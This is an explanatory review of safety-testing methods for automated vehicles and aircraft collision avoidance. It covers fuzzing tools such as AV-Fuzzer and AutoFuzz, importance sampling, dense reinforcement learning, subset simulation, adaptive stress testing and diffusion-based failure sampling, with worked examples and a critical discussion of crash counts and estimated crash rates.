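The "13 critical scenarios" are therefore individual crashes, not 13 different faults. Li and colleagues sorted them into five types by trajectory and probable cause:

- A car overtook Apollo, cut in and slowed down. Apollo did not predict the cut-in and hit the car from behind.
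- Apollo planned a long, curved path around two slow cars. When they sped up it kept to its plan, drove between two lanes and hit one of them.
- A slow car drifted into Apollo's lane. Apollo put its speed at zero when it was really 4.56 m/s. In another case, it predicted the car's path correctly but tried to overtake anyway.
- The car ahead ran into a stationary car and stopped dead. Apollo was travelling at 41 km/h and began to brake 7.3 metres away, but needed 8.75 metres.
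- Two cars drove side by side. Apollo's perception system took them for one car in the next lane, and Apollo hit the other.

In another 180 hours, AV-Fuzzer found 46 more crashes, all of the same five types. The researchers took this as a sign that the search had found all the types there were. The later crash rate also weakens their main comparison, of 13 crashes against five in 20 hours. Forty-six crashes in 180 hours is about five per 20 hours, the same number that adaptive stress testing found in its only 20-hour count. AV-Fuzzer's first 20 hours may have been lucky, but the researchers ran only one search per method in each setting, so we can't tell. Later crashes may also have been harder to find because the restarts steer away from familiar trajectories. Finding five types against two after 200 hours is better evidence for the tool than finding 13 crashes against five.

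The crashes themselves are now history. They came from Apollo 3.5, and by 2021 researchers were testing version 6.0.

### When many crashes are the same crash

A search that rewards dangerous scenarios tends to keep finding similar ones. Zhong, Kaiser and Ray (2021), in *Neural Network Guided Evolutionary Fuzzing for Finding Traffic Violations of Autonomous Vehicles*, found several reasons why AV-Fuzzer does this. Its mutation rate is low and its population has only four scenarios. Each local search starts from copies of the best scenario so far, so the tool searches the same area again if that scenario hasn't changed. After a restart, the new scenarios differ from the old ones but can be very similar to each other.

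AutoFuzz looks for collisions and for cases where the vehicle leaves its lane or the road. It varies starting positions, speeds, weather and the rules that road users follow, and it rejects near-copies. By default, two violations of the same kind count as unique if at least 10% of their parameters differ by at least 50% of their range, which means three parameters in a scenario with 26. (The paper's table of thresholds seems to swap these two percentages.) For example, if a car's speed can vary from 0 to 10 m/s, 2 and 8 m/s count as different, but 3 and 4 m/s do not.

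The number of unique violations depends heavily on these thresholds. Zhong and colleagues tried nine combinations on one scenario, with 300 runs each. AutoFuzz found between 161 and 175 unique violations with five of the combinations, and 35 and 26 with two others. It found none with the last two because it could no longer generate a scenario that differed enough from the earlier ones.

AutoFuzz also uses a small neural network to choose which scenarios to simulate. After each generation, it trains the network on all the runs so far to predict from the parameters alone whether a scenario will end in a violation. It then uses the network to rank the new candidates and keeps the highest-ranked. If the network's confidence that one of these will end in a violation is low, AutoFuzz calculates how the prediction would change with each parameter and adjusts the parameters in small steps to raise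 that confidence. It stops when the confidence exceeds 0.9 or the next step would make the scenario too similar to a known violation.

Some crashes occur only in a very narrow range of parameter values. In one scenario, the tested car followed another car through a right turn, and the car ahead hid a pedestrian. The tested car hit the pedestrian when the car ahead started at 3 m/s. At 4 m/s, the tested car saw the pedestrian sooner and stopped, and at 2 m/s, it was moving slowly enough to stop. AV-Fuzzer missed this crash because it kept generating scenarios in which the tested car hit the car ahead.

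Zhong and colleagues then compared the tools on Apollo 6.0, in a left turn across an oncoming vehicle and a crossing pedestrian. Averaged over six searches, AutoFuzz found 76 unique collisions in 240 runs and AV-Fuzzer found 16. This comparison comes closest to an independent test of AV-Fuzzer's lead, and it did not reproduce that lead. In four scenarios in the CARLA simulator, AV-Fuzzer also found fewer unique violations than a plain genetic algorithm with a duplicate filter had found while collecting AutoFuzz's starting data.

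The comparison with AV-Fuzzer favored AutoFuzz, because the scoring rule matched AutoFuzz's own filter and its developers had adapted AV-Fuzzer to a kind of scenario it was not designed for. A fairer comparison is with an older neural-network method to which they added the same filter. That method found 51 unique collisions on Apollo, fewer than AutoFuzz, so AutoFuzz's ranking and adjustment steps do seem to help.

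Crashes from unique inputs can still share a fault. In 700 runs, AutoFuzz found 575 unique violations by a camera-based driving system called LBC. The researchers retrained LBC on images from up to 91 such crash scenarios, which another controller had driven safely. LBC then passed between 75 and 100 of 100 other scenarios in which it had crashed, depending on the traffic situation. So little training would hardly have fixed so many crashes if each had its own cause. But the test scenarios came from the same search as the training scenarios, so the improvement may not carry over to other roads.

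Comparing what happened in each crash gives much lower counts. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, from the CCTest team, examined 330 scenarios from the tool DoppelTest, 52 of which ended in accidents. It found only four distinct cases among the 52, as the other 48 differed only in road users that should not have affected the tested car.

But driving software sometimes reacts to such road users. The autopilot LMDrive merged safely ahead of a car 35 metres from the merge point. When a second car followed the first, at 45 metres, LMDrive waited for both to pass. A filter that removes "irrelevant" cars could therefore remove a car that causes a failure.

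### Trading danger for variety

A search can test near a known crash, where another is likely, or somewhere new, where it will probably find nothing. *DiCriTest* (Chu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) switches between the two based on the recent failure rate. It divides the parameter space into boxes and records the number of runs in each and the share that failed. While the recent failure rate is above a threshold, the tool makes small changes to sensitive scenarios, where a slight change in the parameters has a large effect on safety. When the rate falls below the threshold, it moves to untested boxes. For one of the two driving systems tested, the threshold was 10% of the last 100 runs.

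Across five test beds, DiCriTest found an average of 56% more failures than MDPFuzz, a general tool for testing decision-making software. The individual gains were 20%, 22%, 25%, 31% and 183%. Only two of the test beds involved driving, with 600 runs each; the others included aircraft collision avoidance and a walking robot. The gain was 183% for a driving system trained by trial and error and 25% for one that imitates other drivers.

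The tool also spread its runs more widely, covering 42 boxes instead of 9 for the first driving system and 67 instead of 14 for the second. Covering more boxes did not always produce more varied driving. For the first system, the measure of a trajectory's similarity to earlier ones was about 4,000 times as high as with MDPFuzz. Chu and colleagues attribute this to the same kind of failure turning up in different parts of the parameter space, and an engineer would consider many of those failures duplicates.

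The trade-off was studied only on the aircraft system. A setting called α determines what share of the exploration goes to untested boxes next to dangerous ones, and the rest goes to untested boxes anywhere. Each row in the table represents 100,000 runs.

| α | Failures | Boxes covered | Average distance between failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 752 | 98 | 6,776 |
| 0.4 | 636 | 111 | 7,530 |
| 0.8 | 973 | 135 | 6,211 |
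| 1 | 820 | 150 | 6,370 |

Chu and colleagues conclude that a higher α brings more failures and less variety. Their results support this only in part, because the number of covered boxes rises with α. They chose an α of 0.8 using a formula that gives half the weight to the number of failures, but it scored only slightly higher than an α of 1 (0.66 against 0.64). A team that cared more about variety could reasonably choose 1.

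Javanmardi, Rajesh and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Safety-Critical Scenario Generation for Automated Vehicles*, preserve variety during the search by comparing crashes on two angles, measured when the cars are closest: the difference between the cars' headings, and the direction of the other car as seen from the tested one. They score a collision as half the speed at which the cars meet, and a near miss as the negative of the distance between them.

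Suppose a generation contains two side impacts, at 20 and 18 m/s, whose angles differ by five degrees, and a rear-end collision at 4 m/s. Their scores are 10, 9 and 2. The method starts with the most severe crash and groups it with any others at similar angles (within about 17 degrees if both angles differ equally). The 18 m/s impact joins that group, while the rear-end collision starts its own. The most severe member of each group passes to the next generation, so the rear-end collision is kept, whereas a search for severity alone would favour the two side impacts.

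The researchers compared grouping by angle with grouping by parameters, using 500 scenarios per generation, 60 generations and ten repeated searches. In the search they describe in detail, grouping by angle produced four distinct crashes at an intersection, while grouping by parameters produced six that fell into two groups. At a roundabout, grouping by angle produced three distinct crashes, and grouping by parameters produced nine that also fell into two groups. Average variety across the ten searches was also higher with grouping by angle, which is expected because the same angles are used to guide the search and measure its success.

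The tested car ran no driving software. It followed a fixed path at 5 m/s whatever happened, so each simulation needed very little computing time. At AV-Fuzzer's 3.6 minutes a run, the 30,000 runs in one search would take 75 days on one machine.

Angles also describe the impact rather than its cause. In four of AV-Fuzzer's five crash types, Apollo rear-ends another car because of a missed prediction, a wrong speed estimate, late braking or two cars mistaken for one. Javanmardi and colleagues' method could merge most of these and keep only the most severe. Grouping by cause requires the software's internal records, which engineers usually examine after the search.

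### Crashes that no driver could avoid

The main objection to all these searches is that the easiest way to cause a crash is to make the surrounding traffic drive badly. AV-Fuzzer's score improves whether Apollo makes a mistake or another car swerves in front of it too close to avoid. In the 2026 study, the other car's speed could reach 30 m/s (108 km/h), even on the roundabout. Taking a curve with a radius of 20 metres at that speed would require a sideways acceleration of 45 m/s², far more than ordinary tyres can provide. The search favours such speeds because faster impacts score higher.

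The CCTest paper collects figures from other studies on who caused the simulated accidents. In a manual review of 192 accidents generated with AV-Fuzzer, other cars were at fault in 151 (79%). They were at fault in 10 of 31 accidents generated with DriveFuzz, another tool. When one study placed cars at random and moved them at constant speed, the other cars caused all 1,109 accidents.

The first of these figures seems to contradict the original AV-Fuzzer study. Li and colleagues counted a crash only if Apollo had failed to keep a safe distance or to give way, and they judged all the crashes they found to be avoidable. The 192 accidents were a different set, and the later reviewers may have included crashes that the original rules would have excluded. A team that runs the tool without a strict filter will probably spend most of its time reviewing crashes caused by other drivers.

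Rules for assigning blame depend on what counts as normal traffic. In one crash, the car ahead of Apollo hit a stationary car and Apollo then rear-ended it, which made Apollo at fault under AV-Fuzzer's rules. CCTest assumes that everyone else obeys the traffic rules, so it would probably exclude this crash. A developer should want to know about it, because with constant braking Apollo would have hit the car at about 17 km/h, and braking an eighth of a second earlier would have prevented the collision.

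An avoidability filter instead checks whether any safe response existed. One version runs a reference controller in the same scenario and keeps the crash only if that controller avoids it. Another uses a solver to look for a safe path. Both can discard real faults, because a crash may be avoidable even if the reference controller crashes or the solver finds no safe path. The CCTest paper also points out that finding a safe response in general can be as hard as building an autopilot. AutoFuzz uses a simpler filter, which ignores collisions in which the tested car had stopped and, for camera-based systems, those outside the camera's view.

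CCTest avoids this difficulty by testing only simple priority conflicts, but that excludes most of the complicated traffic that evolutionary search is good at exploring. Apollo's confusion of two cars driving side by side, for example, would be hard to find this way.

But CCTest found a fault in Apollo that no search for crashes would reveal. In 12.7% of the merging tests, Apollo waited even though it had room to go and had gone first in a harder test. Waiting keeps the safety potential high, so AV-Fuzzer would discard these scenarios. Like the end-to-end autopilots, Apollo also failed some tests after passing harder ones (3.9% of the lane-change tests).

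Some methods limit the surrounding traffic to realistic behaviour. In DoppelTest, the software under test drives every car, starting from rest, so no car is there just to cause a crash. This also removes the careless and aggressive drivers that an automated vehicle will meet on real roads. Other methods make the surrounding cars follow patterns from recorded traffic. Even with these constraints, the search selects dangerous scenarios, so a count such as AV-Fuzzer's 59 crashes in 200 hours doesn't show how often Apollo would crash on the road.

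## Estimating crash rates by oversampling dangerous traffic

Importance sampling, unlike a search such as AV-Fuzzer's, can estimate a crash rate. The tester knows how much more common each dangerous case is in the test than in natural traffic, and divides the weight of each crash by that factor.

### Ten million runs or 9,900

Suppose a vehicle crashes in a fraction p of runs when the surrounding traffic behaves naturally. Ordinary random sampling, also known as Monte Carlo, estimates p by dividing the number of crashes by the number of runs, n. The relative error of this estimate (its standard deviation divided by p) is

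√((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np)

Estimating a crash rate with a relative error of 10% takes about 100 crashes. If the true rate is 1 crash per 100,000 runs, that means about 10 million runs.

Importance sampling replaces the natural distribution of runs, P, with another distribution, q, that contains more danger. Each run x gets a likelihood weight, W(x) = P(x)/q(x). The estimate is the average of I(x)·W(x) over all runs, where I is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is

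Σ q(x) · I(x) · P(x)/q(x) = Σ I(x) · P(x) = p

Because q cancels out, the estimate is right on average for any q that gives every possible crash some chance of occurring. The choice of q affects only how widely the estimates scatter. For a single run, the variance is

E[I·W²] − p²

where E is the average over runs drawn from q. Suppose q makes crashes 1,000 times as common, so that 1% of runs end in one, and every crash has a weight of 1/1,000. The first term is then 0.01 × 0.000001 = 10⁻⁸, and p² is 10⁻¹⁰. The variance is 99 times p², and a relative error of 10% takes 99/0.01 = 9,900 runs. They contain about 99 crashes, nearly as many as the 10 million ordinary runs.

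### One crash with a weight of 10

That example gave every crash the same weight. Suppose instead that half of the natural crashes happen when a car cuts in and half when the car ahead brakes hard. The tester makes cut-in crashes 1,000 times as common as in natural traffic, but with so many cut-ins, hard braking happens less often, and braking crashes become a tenth as common. Each cut-in crash now has a weight of 1/1,000, and each braking crash has a weight of 10.

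In 9,900 runs, the tester can expect about 50 cut-in crashes and has a 0.5% chance of seeing a braking crash. The estimate therefore almost always comes out near 1 in 200,000, half the true rate, with an apparent relative error of 14%. If one braking crash does occur, it adds 10/9,900 to the estimate, raising it to about 1 in 1,000, or 100 times the true rate. The estimates still average out to the right value over many repetitions, but a single experiment gives a bad estimate whether or not a braking crash occurs. Reaching a relative error of 10% would now take 50 million runs, five times as many as with ordinary sampling.

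A single crash that dominates the total is an obvious warning sign, but it is more likely that the braking crash never appears and the results show no sign of a problem.

### Tuning the danger with recorded lane changes

In *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane-Change Scenarios*, Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2017) applied importance sampling to cut-ins. Ninety-eight cars in a Michigan recording programme had recorded 403,581 lane changes by other vehicles. The researchers used the 173,692 in which the gap was closing to model the other car's speed, the gap and the time to collision (TTC). They worked with 1/gap and 1/TTC, which puts the dangerous cases in the upper tail of each distribution, and then skewed the distributions to draw from that tail more often.

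The cross-entropy method set the amount of skew by repeatedly fitting the sampling distribution to the most dangerous runs so far. In a made-up example with one parameter, 1/gap follows an exponential distribution with an average of 0.02 per metre, and the vehicle crashes whenever the gap is under 5 metres. The natural crash probability is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000, so a first batch of 1,000 runs will probably contain no crash. The method therefore starts with the tenth of the runs that have the smallest gaps, weights them to match natural traffic, and uses their average 1/gap as the mean of the sampling distribution for the next batch.

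| Batch | Average 1/gap in the batch | Runs used for the next fit | New average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | closest tenth (gap under 21.7 m) | 0.066 |
| 2 | 0.066 | closest tenth (gap under 6.6 m) | 0.172 |
| 3 | 0.172 | all crashes (gap under 5 m), 31% of runs | 0.220 |

With an average of 0.22, about 40% of runs end in a crash. The tester then needs about 1,300 runs for a relative error of 10%, compared with 2.2 million under ordinary sampling.

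Zhao and colleagues estimated how often a modelled automated vehicle would have conflicts, crashes and injuries, and reported that their method was about 2,000 to 20,000 times as fast as ordinary driving. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) tested an entire driving system, including deep-learning perception and control, on a simulated motorway. Their adaptive importance sampling was only 2 to 20 times as fast as ordinary sampling. The two results are not directly comparable, because the possible gain also depends on how rare the crashes are.

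### Why most of the traffic has to stay natural

A few numbers can describe a cut-in, but in continuous traffic many drivers make a new decision every moment, which makes the weights much harder to control. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023), from the University of Michigan, addresses this problem.

The researchers simulated traffic in SUMO, an open-source simulator. SUMO's standard drivers are designed never to crash, so the researchers replaced them with a statistical model that they fitted to recordings from two Michigan programmes, including the one Zhao and colleagues had used. Every tenth of a second, the model gives each car a probability for each of 33 manoeuvres: a left lane change, a right lane change, and 31 accelerations between −4 and 2 m/s². The simulator then draws one manoeuvre per car. Most draws are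 uneventful, but occasionally a car brakes or changes lanes at a dangerous moment.

The weight of a run is the product of the weights of all its decisions:

W = product over all steps of P(manoeuvre, given the situation) / q(manoeuvre, given the situation)

Suppose a driver would naturally make a dangerous cut-in at 1 decision in 10,000, and the tester raises this to 1 in 10. A cut-in multiplies the run's weight by 1/1,000, while each decision not to cut in multiplies it by 0.9999/0.9, or about 1.11. A 400-metre run at 30 m/s contains about 130 decisions. If the tester raised the probability at every decision and the driver never cut in, the run's weight would be nearly 900,000, and a crash from any other cause would dominate the estimate. If the tester raised the probability at only three decisions, a run without a cut-in would have a weight of about 1.4.

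Feng and colleagues therefore interfere with one car at a time, and only at critical moments. They use a formula that cautiously estimates the risk of a crash within a short time, such as the next second, to identify the most dangerous car and manoeuvre. A neural network then sets the probability of that manoeuvre between 0.1% and 99.9%. The car's other manoeuvres share the remaining probability in their natural proportions, and every other car keeps driving naturally.

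### Training on fewer than 1% of the steps

The network learns by reinforcement learning, trying out decisions and adjusting them to raise a score. A run without a crash scores 0, and a run with a crash scores minus the product of two weights. One weight is calculated with the network's current probabilities and the other with the probabilities that produced the training run. On average, this score equals minus the E[I·W²] term in the variance formula, so raising the score reduces the estimate's variance.

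A fixed rule generated the training runs, giving the dangerous manoeuvre a probability of 1% at critical moments. When the network generated its own training runs instead, the resulting test underestimated the crash rate. Once the network gives a manoeuvre a very low probability, its training runs include almost none of the crashes that manoeuvre causes, so training doesn't penalise the network for their huge weights.

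Crashes remain rare even in these training runs, and most steps don't affect whether a crash occurs. Ordinary reinforcement learning still adjusts the network for every step according to how the run ended. If only seven of 1,000 decisions mattered, the adjustments for the other 993 would cancel out on average but add a lot of noise.

"Dense" reinforcement learning removes those steps from the training data and joins the remaining ones, although the simulator still runs the removed steps. Feng and colleagues proved that this leaves the average adjustment unchanged. They also proved that its variance falls at least in proportion to the share of steps kept, under an assumption they consider valid early in training.

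In a simpler test of the idea, a network controlled the eight cars nearest the tested vehicle and earned a reward for every crash. Removing uncritical steps eliminated 80.5% of the runs entirely and 99.3% of all steps. The dense version, trained on the remaining steps, learned to raise the crash rate, while the ordinary version made no progress. In one crash, a car cut in and forced the tested vehicle to brake, which gave a second car room to change lanes 2.8 seconds later. The 28 steps in between were uncritical, so removing them linked the two manoeuvres directly in the training data.

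### How well the weighted rate matched

To check the accuracy, the researchers simulated 400-metre runs on a two-lane motorway with natural traffic and with the trained traffic.

| | Natural traffic | Trained traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 234 million | 3.15 million |
| Share of runs with a crash, before weighting | 0.0000158% | 0.321% |
| Crashes (runs × share) | about 37 | about 10,000 |

After weighting, the crash rate, crash types, impact speeds and near misses in the trained traffic agreed with those in natural traffic within the precision of the comparison.

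But 37 crashes allow only a rough comparison. The natural crash rate has a relative error of about 16%, so the check would have revealed a twofold error but could easily have failed to reveal a 20% error. Dividing the 37 crashes by type leaves even fewer for each comparison.

Feng and colleagues measured speed by the number of runs needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30% at 90% confidence. Natural traffic needed 190 million runs, which would contain about 30 crashes. The trained traffic needed 91,000 runs on average, which contain about 290 crashes. The test was therefore only 2,100 times as fast, although crashes were 20,000 times as common, because the crashes had unequal weights. With equal weights, about 30 crashes would have been enough here too.

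The gain was similar on a three-lane motorway but fell for the longest trips. The figures for natural traffic were calculated from the crash rate.

| Length of each run | Runs needed in natural traffic | Runs needed in trained traffic | Times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m | 100 million | 44,000 | 2,300 |
| 2 km | 25 million | 17,000 | 1,500 |
| 4 km | 9.4 million | 4,500 | 2,100 |
| 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |

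At a busy roundabout modelled on a real one in Germany, the test was about 2,400 times as fast.

The researchers also put a second vehicle model into the motorway traffic without retraining the network, and the test was still about 1,000 times as fast. This could save developers from retraining the traffic for every software release, but it is not guaranteed to work. A new release may crash in a situation that the risk formula rates as harmless, where the other cars still drive naturally. If the traffic drove naturally throughout the run, that crash would have a weight of 1 and count as much as 20,000 average crashes.

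### A real car in simulated traffic

The Michigan team also tested a real Lincoln MKZ, running Autoware, on a 4-kilometre motorway loop at the American Center for Mobility and on the streets of Mcity, the university's test site. All the other cars existed only in the simulator, which sent their positions to the Lincoln by radio with an average delay of 33 milliseconds. The team also drew the virtual cars into the camera images, but the driving software used the radio messages, so the experiment did not test whether the vehicle could detect other cars.

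The crash rate estimate reached the 30% precision target after 156 tests on the motorway loop and 117 at Mcity. The researchers calculated that testing in natural traffic would have taken 25 million and 21 million tests, respectively. These experiments are the basis for the paper's headline claim that the method can be 100,000 times as fast.

That figure depends on a simpler traffic model, which used standard formulas for following other cars and changing lanes, plus some randomness. The team expected the full model to need about 10,000 laps, too many for an academic group. The crash rates therefore apply only to the simplified traffic, and nobody could drive the 25 million laps needed to check them. With so few tests, the 30% margin reflects only the kinds of crash that happened to occur, and a rare kind with a large weight could change the result completely.

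### Reaching rare crashes in stages

Subset simulation takes another route to a crash rate. It breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones:

P(crash) = P(level 1) × P(level 2, given level 1) × … × P(crash, given the last level)

The tester draws 10,000 natural scenarios, keeps the 1,000 that came closest to a crash, and uses them to generate 10,000 new ones that are all at least that close. The closest 1,000 of those start the next level. Because each level keeps 10% of its scenarios, five levels reach events with a probability of 1 in 100,000, using about 50,000 runs.

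Markov chain Monte Carlo generates the new scenarios by changing existing ones in small steps. If the new values are less common in natural traffic, the method accepts them only some of the time. It then simulates the new scenario and keeps it if the run is still close enough to a crash. Otherwise it counts the old scenario again. These rules keep the scenarios within each level in the same proportions as in natural traffic.

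In 2025, Ji and colleagues used subset simulation with an adaptive form of this step to test driving systems in car-following situations. According to Song and colleagues, the method learns the distribution of scenarios from recorded traffic, scores the risk of each run and moves towards rarer and more dangerous scenarios. Engineers at the car manufacturer in Song and colleagues' review already used similar techniques but saw scenarios with many parameters as a key limitation.

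Gyllenhammar, Åsljung and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Injury Risk Assessment for Automated Driving Systems Using Subset Simulation*, compared subset simulation with ordinary sampling. They fitted a 15-parameter model to 12,443 recorded cut-ins and used it to test an adaptive cruise control with emergency braking. They limited the system's view to 30 metres because the unrestricted version crashed so rarely that ordinary sampling would have needed billions of runs. They measured closeness to a severe crash by the braking needed before a collision and by the impact speed once one occurred, so that the search would find severe crashes as well as frequent ones.

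| | Subset simulation (average of 36 repeats) | Ordinary sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Runs per estimate | 96,000 | 193 million |
| Serious or worse injuries per million cut-ins | 21 | 6.6 |
| Critical or worse injuries per million cut-ins | 2.2 | 0.53 |

Subset simulation needed about 2,000 times fewer runs than the slower method it was compared with, but it overestimated the risk by a factor of three to four. Repeated estimates differed by only about 12%, so an engineer who only repeated the subset simulation would have trusted the wrong figure.

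Gyllenhammar and colleagues suspect that the gap comes from the curves that convert impact speed into injury risk, partly because subset simulation reached extremely severe collisions that ordinary sampling never produced. Those collisions can't be the main reason. They never occurred in 193 million ordinary runs, so by the 3/n rule their frequency is probably below 1 in 60 million, which could explain only about 1% of the gap in critical injuries. The formula for combining the levels of subset simulation may be a likelier cause. It assumes that 10% of the runs pass each level, but the researchers let only 5% pass the first one. If they used the formula unchanged, their estimates would be twice as high as they should be.

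Varying the starting parameters is not enough when chance also affects what happens during a run, for example through noise in the perception system. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) handles this with a method related to subset simulation. It monitors runs in progress and branches new runs off those closest to breaking a traffic rule. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, use importance sampling but let the sampling probabilities depend on the current situation. At NASA, Lipkis and Agogino (2025) combine reinforcement learning with Markov chains to generate rare failures and estimate how likely each kind is.

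### A precise rate for the wrong traffic

All these methods estimate how often a vehicle would crash in the modelled traffic. If real drivers cut in dangerously twice as often as the model assumes, every cut-in crash gets half the weight it should have. Running more simulations narrows the margin of error but does not correct this underweighting.

Small errors in the model can greatly change the estimated crash rate, because crashes come from the extreme tail of the distribution, where there are few recordings. In the cross-entropy example, raising the average of 1/gap by 10%, from 0.020 to 0.022, multiplies the crash rate by 2.5. The sensors that recorded the lane changes used by Zhao and colleagues had a distance error of about 5% at 45 metres and 10% at 90 metres.

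The tail may also contain events the tester did not mean to simulate. Gyllenhammar and colleagues' model did not require the other car to start in the next lane, so in some of the most severe "cut-ins" that subset simulation found, that car started almost directly in front of the tested vehicle.

Feng and colleagues' model covers vehicles and road layouts but not weather, and its cars complete every lane change in one second. Their simulated motorway vehicle crashed about 0.6 times per million miles, compared with their figure of 1.9 for the average US driver. The human figure also includes junctions, pedestrians, bad weather and everything else the simulation leaves out, so we can't conclude from these rates that the vehicle is three times as safe as a person.

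*Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) criticises this line of research, including the work of Zhao and Feng, for covering relatively simple and specific scenarios. Feng and colleagues had similarly said that earlier methods worked mainly for short scenes with few road users. Their own 25-kilometre trips and roundabout partly address this limitation, but mixed city traffic with cyclists and pedestrians would need a much larger model of natural behaviour.

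More data would help. CCAT, the transport research centre that helped fund the Michigan study, reports in *Nature Publication on simulated vehicles that reduce cost and time* (2023) that sensors at intersections in Ann Arbor and Detroit record how cars and pedestrians move and supply data for Mcity's simulations. Testers can compare the model's near misses with recorded ones that they did not use to fit the model. Crashes are much harder to check because even a busy intersection has few of them.

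A comparison between two software releases is less sensitive to these errors than an absolute crash rate. If both releases crash only when another car cuts in, and the model makes cut-ins half as common as they really are, both estimated crash rates are half the true rates and their ratio is still correct. But if the new release has fixed the cut-in crashes and introduced braking crashes, the same error halves the estimated rate for the old release only, and the tester may reject an improvement.

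## Finding failures in a commercial truck planner

The methods described so far change what other road users do. A vehicle can also crash in ordinary traffic because it misjudges where another vehicle is. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tests Torc Robotics' planning software for crashes of this kind. Torc is a Daimler Truck subsidiary that aims to commercialise autonomous long-haul trucks in the United States in 2027.

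In each of the study's runs, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck on a highway, and only the errors in the position that the planner receives for that vehicle vary. Each time step has one lengthwise and one sideways error, so a run of 100 steps would have 200 parameters, compared with five in GUARD's scenarios.

Torc's planner compares long paths, picks one using a hierarchy of rules, and adjusts it for safety and comfort. It also has safety overrides. The researchers connected the planner to Applied Intuition's Object Sim simulator and added the errors without modifying the planner.

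### Errors that grow with distance

The position errors follow a normal distribution with an average of zero. Their standard deviations, in metres, are:

lengthwise: 1 + 0.02 × lengthwise distance

sideways: 0.2 + 0.00625 × sideways distance

For a vehicle 50 metres ahead, the lengthwise error has a standard deviation of 2 metres, so about 95% of the errors are smaller than 4 metres. For a vehicle 3.5 metres to the side, the sideways error has a standard deviation of 0.22 metres.

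Warner and colleagues chose these figures as an upper limit on the errors a perception system may make, rather than taking them from Torc's sensors. They argue that a truck whose sensors stay within this limit should be at least as safe as the simulated one, and that this avoids having to measure the real errors, which are complicated and specific to each set of sensors.

Random errors of this size rarely cause trouble because they vary from moment to moment and largely cancel out. The average of ten independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 metres has a standard deviation of only 0.63 metres. A crash is more likely if the errors are in the same direction, for example if they repeatedly place the other vehicle too far ahead. The chance that ten independent errors all place it at least 2 metres too far ahead is about 1 in 100 million.

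A simple planner can crash even without such a coincidence. The Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for following other cars, crashed in 40.1% of random runs, while Torc's planner did not crash. Researchers had tried the study's two search methods mainly on simple planners, so it was unclear whether the methods would find anything in a commercial one.

### Adaptive stress testing and its origin in aviation

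Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied the software without access to its internal state, so the search program controlled only the simulator's random numbers, which determined how the pilots flew when they were not following an instruction.

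A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found a failure from 18 of 100 starting positions. Random sampling found none in a comparison with equal computing time. In several failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that a simulated pilot took to respond to a first instruction, and the pilot then climbed towards the other aircraft.

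With three aircraft, the search found failures from 25 of 100 starting positions, and some of these failures exposed a design problem. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, so each aircraft could receive conflicting messages from the other two. All three then followed the same climb rate, and their vertical separation did not increase. The developers already knew of the problem and were working on it.

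Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X alongside TCAS, the system it was to replace, and rewarded the search when only one failed. Among 2,700 starting positions, the search found 10 that led to a failure of ACAS X alone and 22 that led to a failure of TCAS alone. A truck developer could compare two software releases the same way to find new scenarios where only the new release fails.

Adaptive stress testing was later applied to cars. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) replaced the original tree search with deep reinforcement learning. The newer method found failures that were more likely to occur, with less effort.

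In the truck study, a reinforcement learning program chooses the position error at each time step, with this scoring:

- At each step, it receives the logarithm of the chosen error's probability density, which is higher for small errors.
- If the run ends in a collision, it receives 0.
- If the run ends without one, it loses 5,000 points plus 1,000 for every metre of the smallest distance between the vehicles.

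At 50 metres, a lengthwise error of 2 metres lowers the score by 0.5 points compared with no error, and an error of 6 metres lowers it by 4.5, as much as nine 2-metre errors. Missing the other vehicle by 1 metre lowers it by 6,000 points, as much as 1,333 errors of 6 metres. The scoring therefore strongly rewards causing a crash by any means, and the preference for likely errors matters mainly when comparing sequences that all cause a crash.

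The size of the penalty for missing strongly affects the result. Warner and colleagues tried different settings, with 300 training runs each. A penalty of 10,000 points led to collisions in 96% of runs, while a penalty of 500 led to collisions in 45%, but with errors that were much more likely to occur.

### Diffusion-based failure sampling

Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, developed the study's other method. It uses a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators, which learns to turn random noise into new examples that resemble its training data. In the truck study, each example is a complete sequence of position errors. The training works as follows:

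1. Draw 500 sequences from the noise model and simulate them.
2. Keep the least safe 30%, meaning the runs in which the vehicles came closest to each other.
3. Train the diffusion model on these sequences and their smallest distances, so that it can generate sequences for a requested distance.
4. Generate 500 new sequences, simulate them, and select and train again.

Adaptive stress testing searches for one best answer, while a diffusion model is trained to reproduce the whole range of its examples. If some dangerous sequences make the other vehicle seem too far ahead and others make it seem too far to the side, the model should learn to generate both kinds.

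### No collisions in 2,000 runs, then hundreds

| | Random sampling | Adaptive stress testing | Diffusion sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | none | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of training runs with a collision | – | 87.7% | 2.4% |
| Evaluation runs | 2,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Share of evaluation runs with a collision | 0% | 94.6% | 3.1% |
| Computing time for evaluation | 26.2 hours | 5.5 hours | 3.9 hours |
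| Computing cost per collision in evaluation | – | $0.02 | $0.52 |
| Average log-likelihood of the errors | – | −2,870 | −1,491 |
| Average squared closing speed at impact | – | 165 | 115 |

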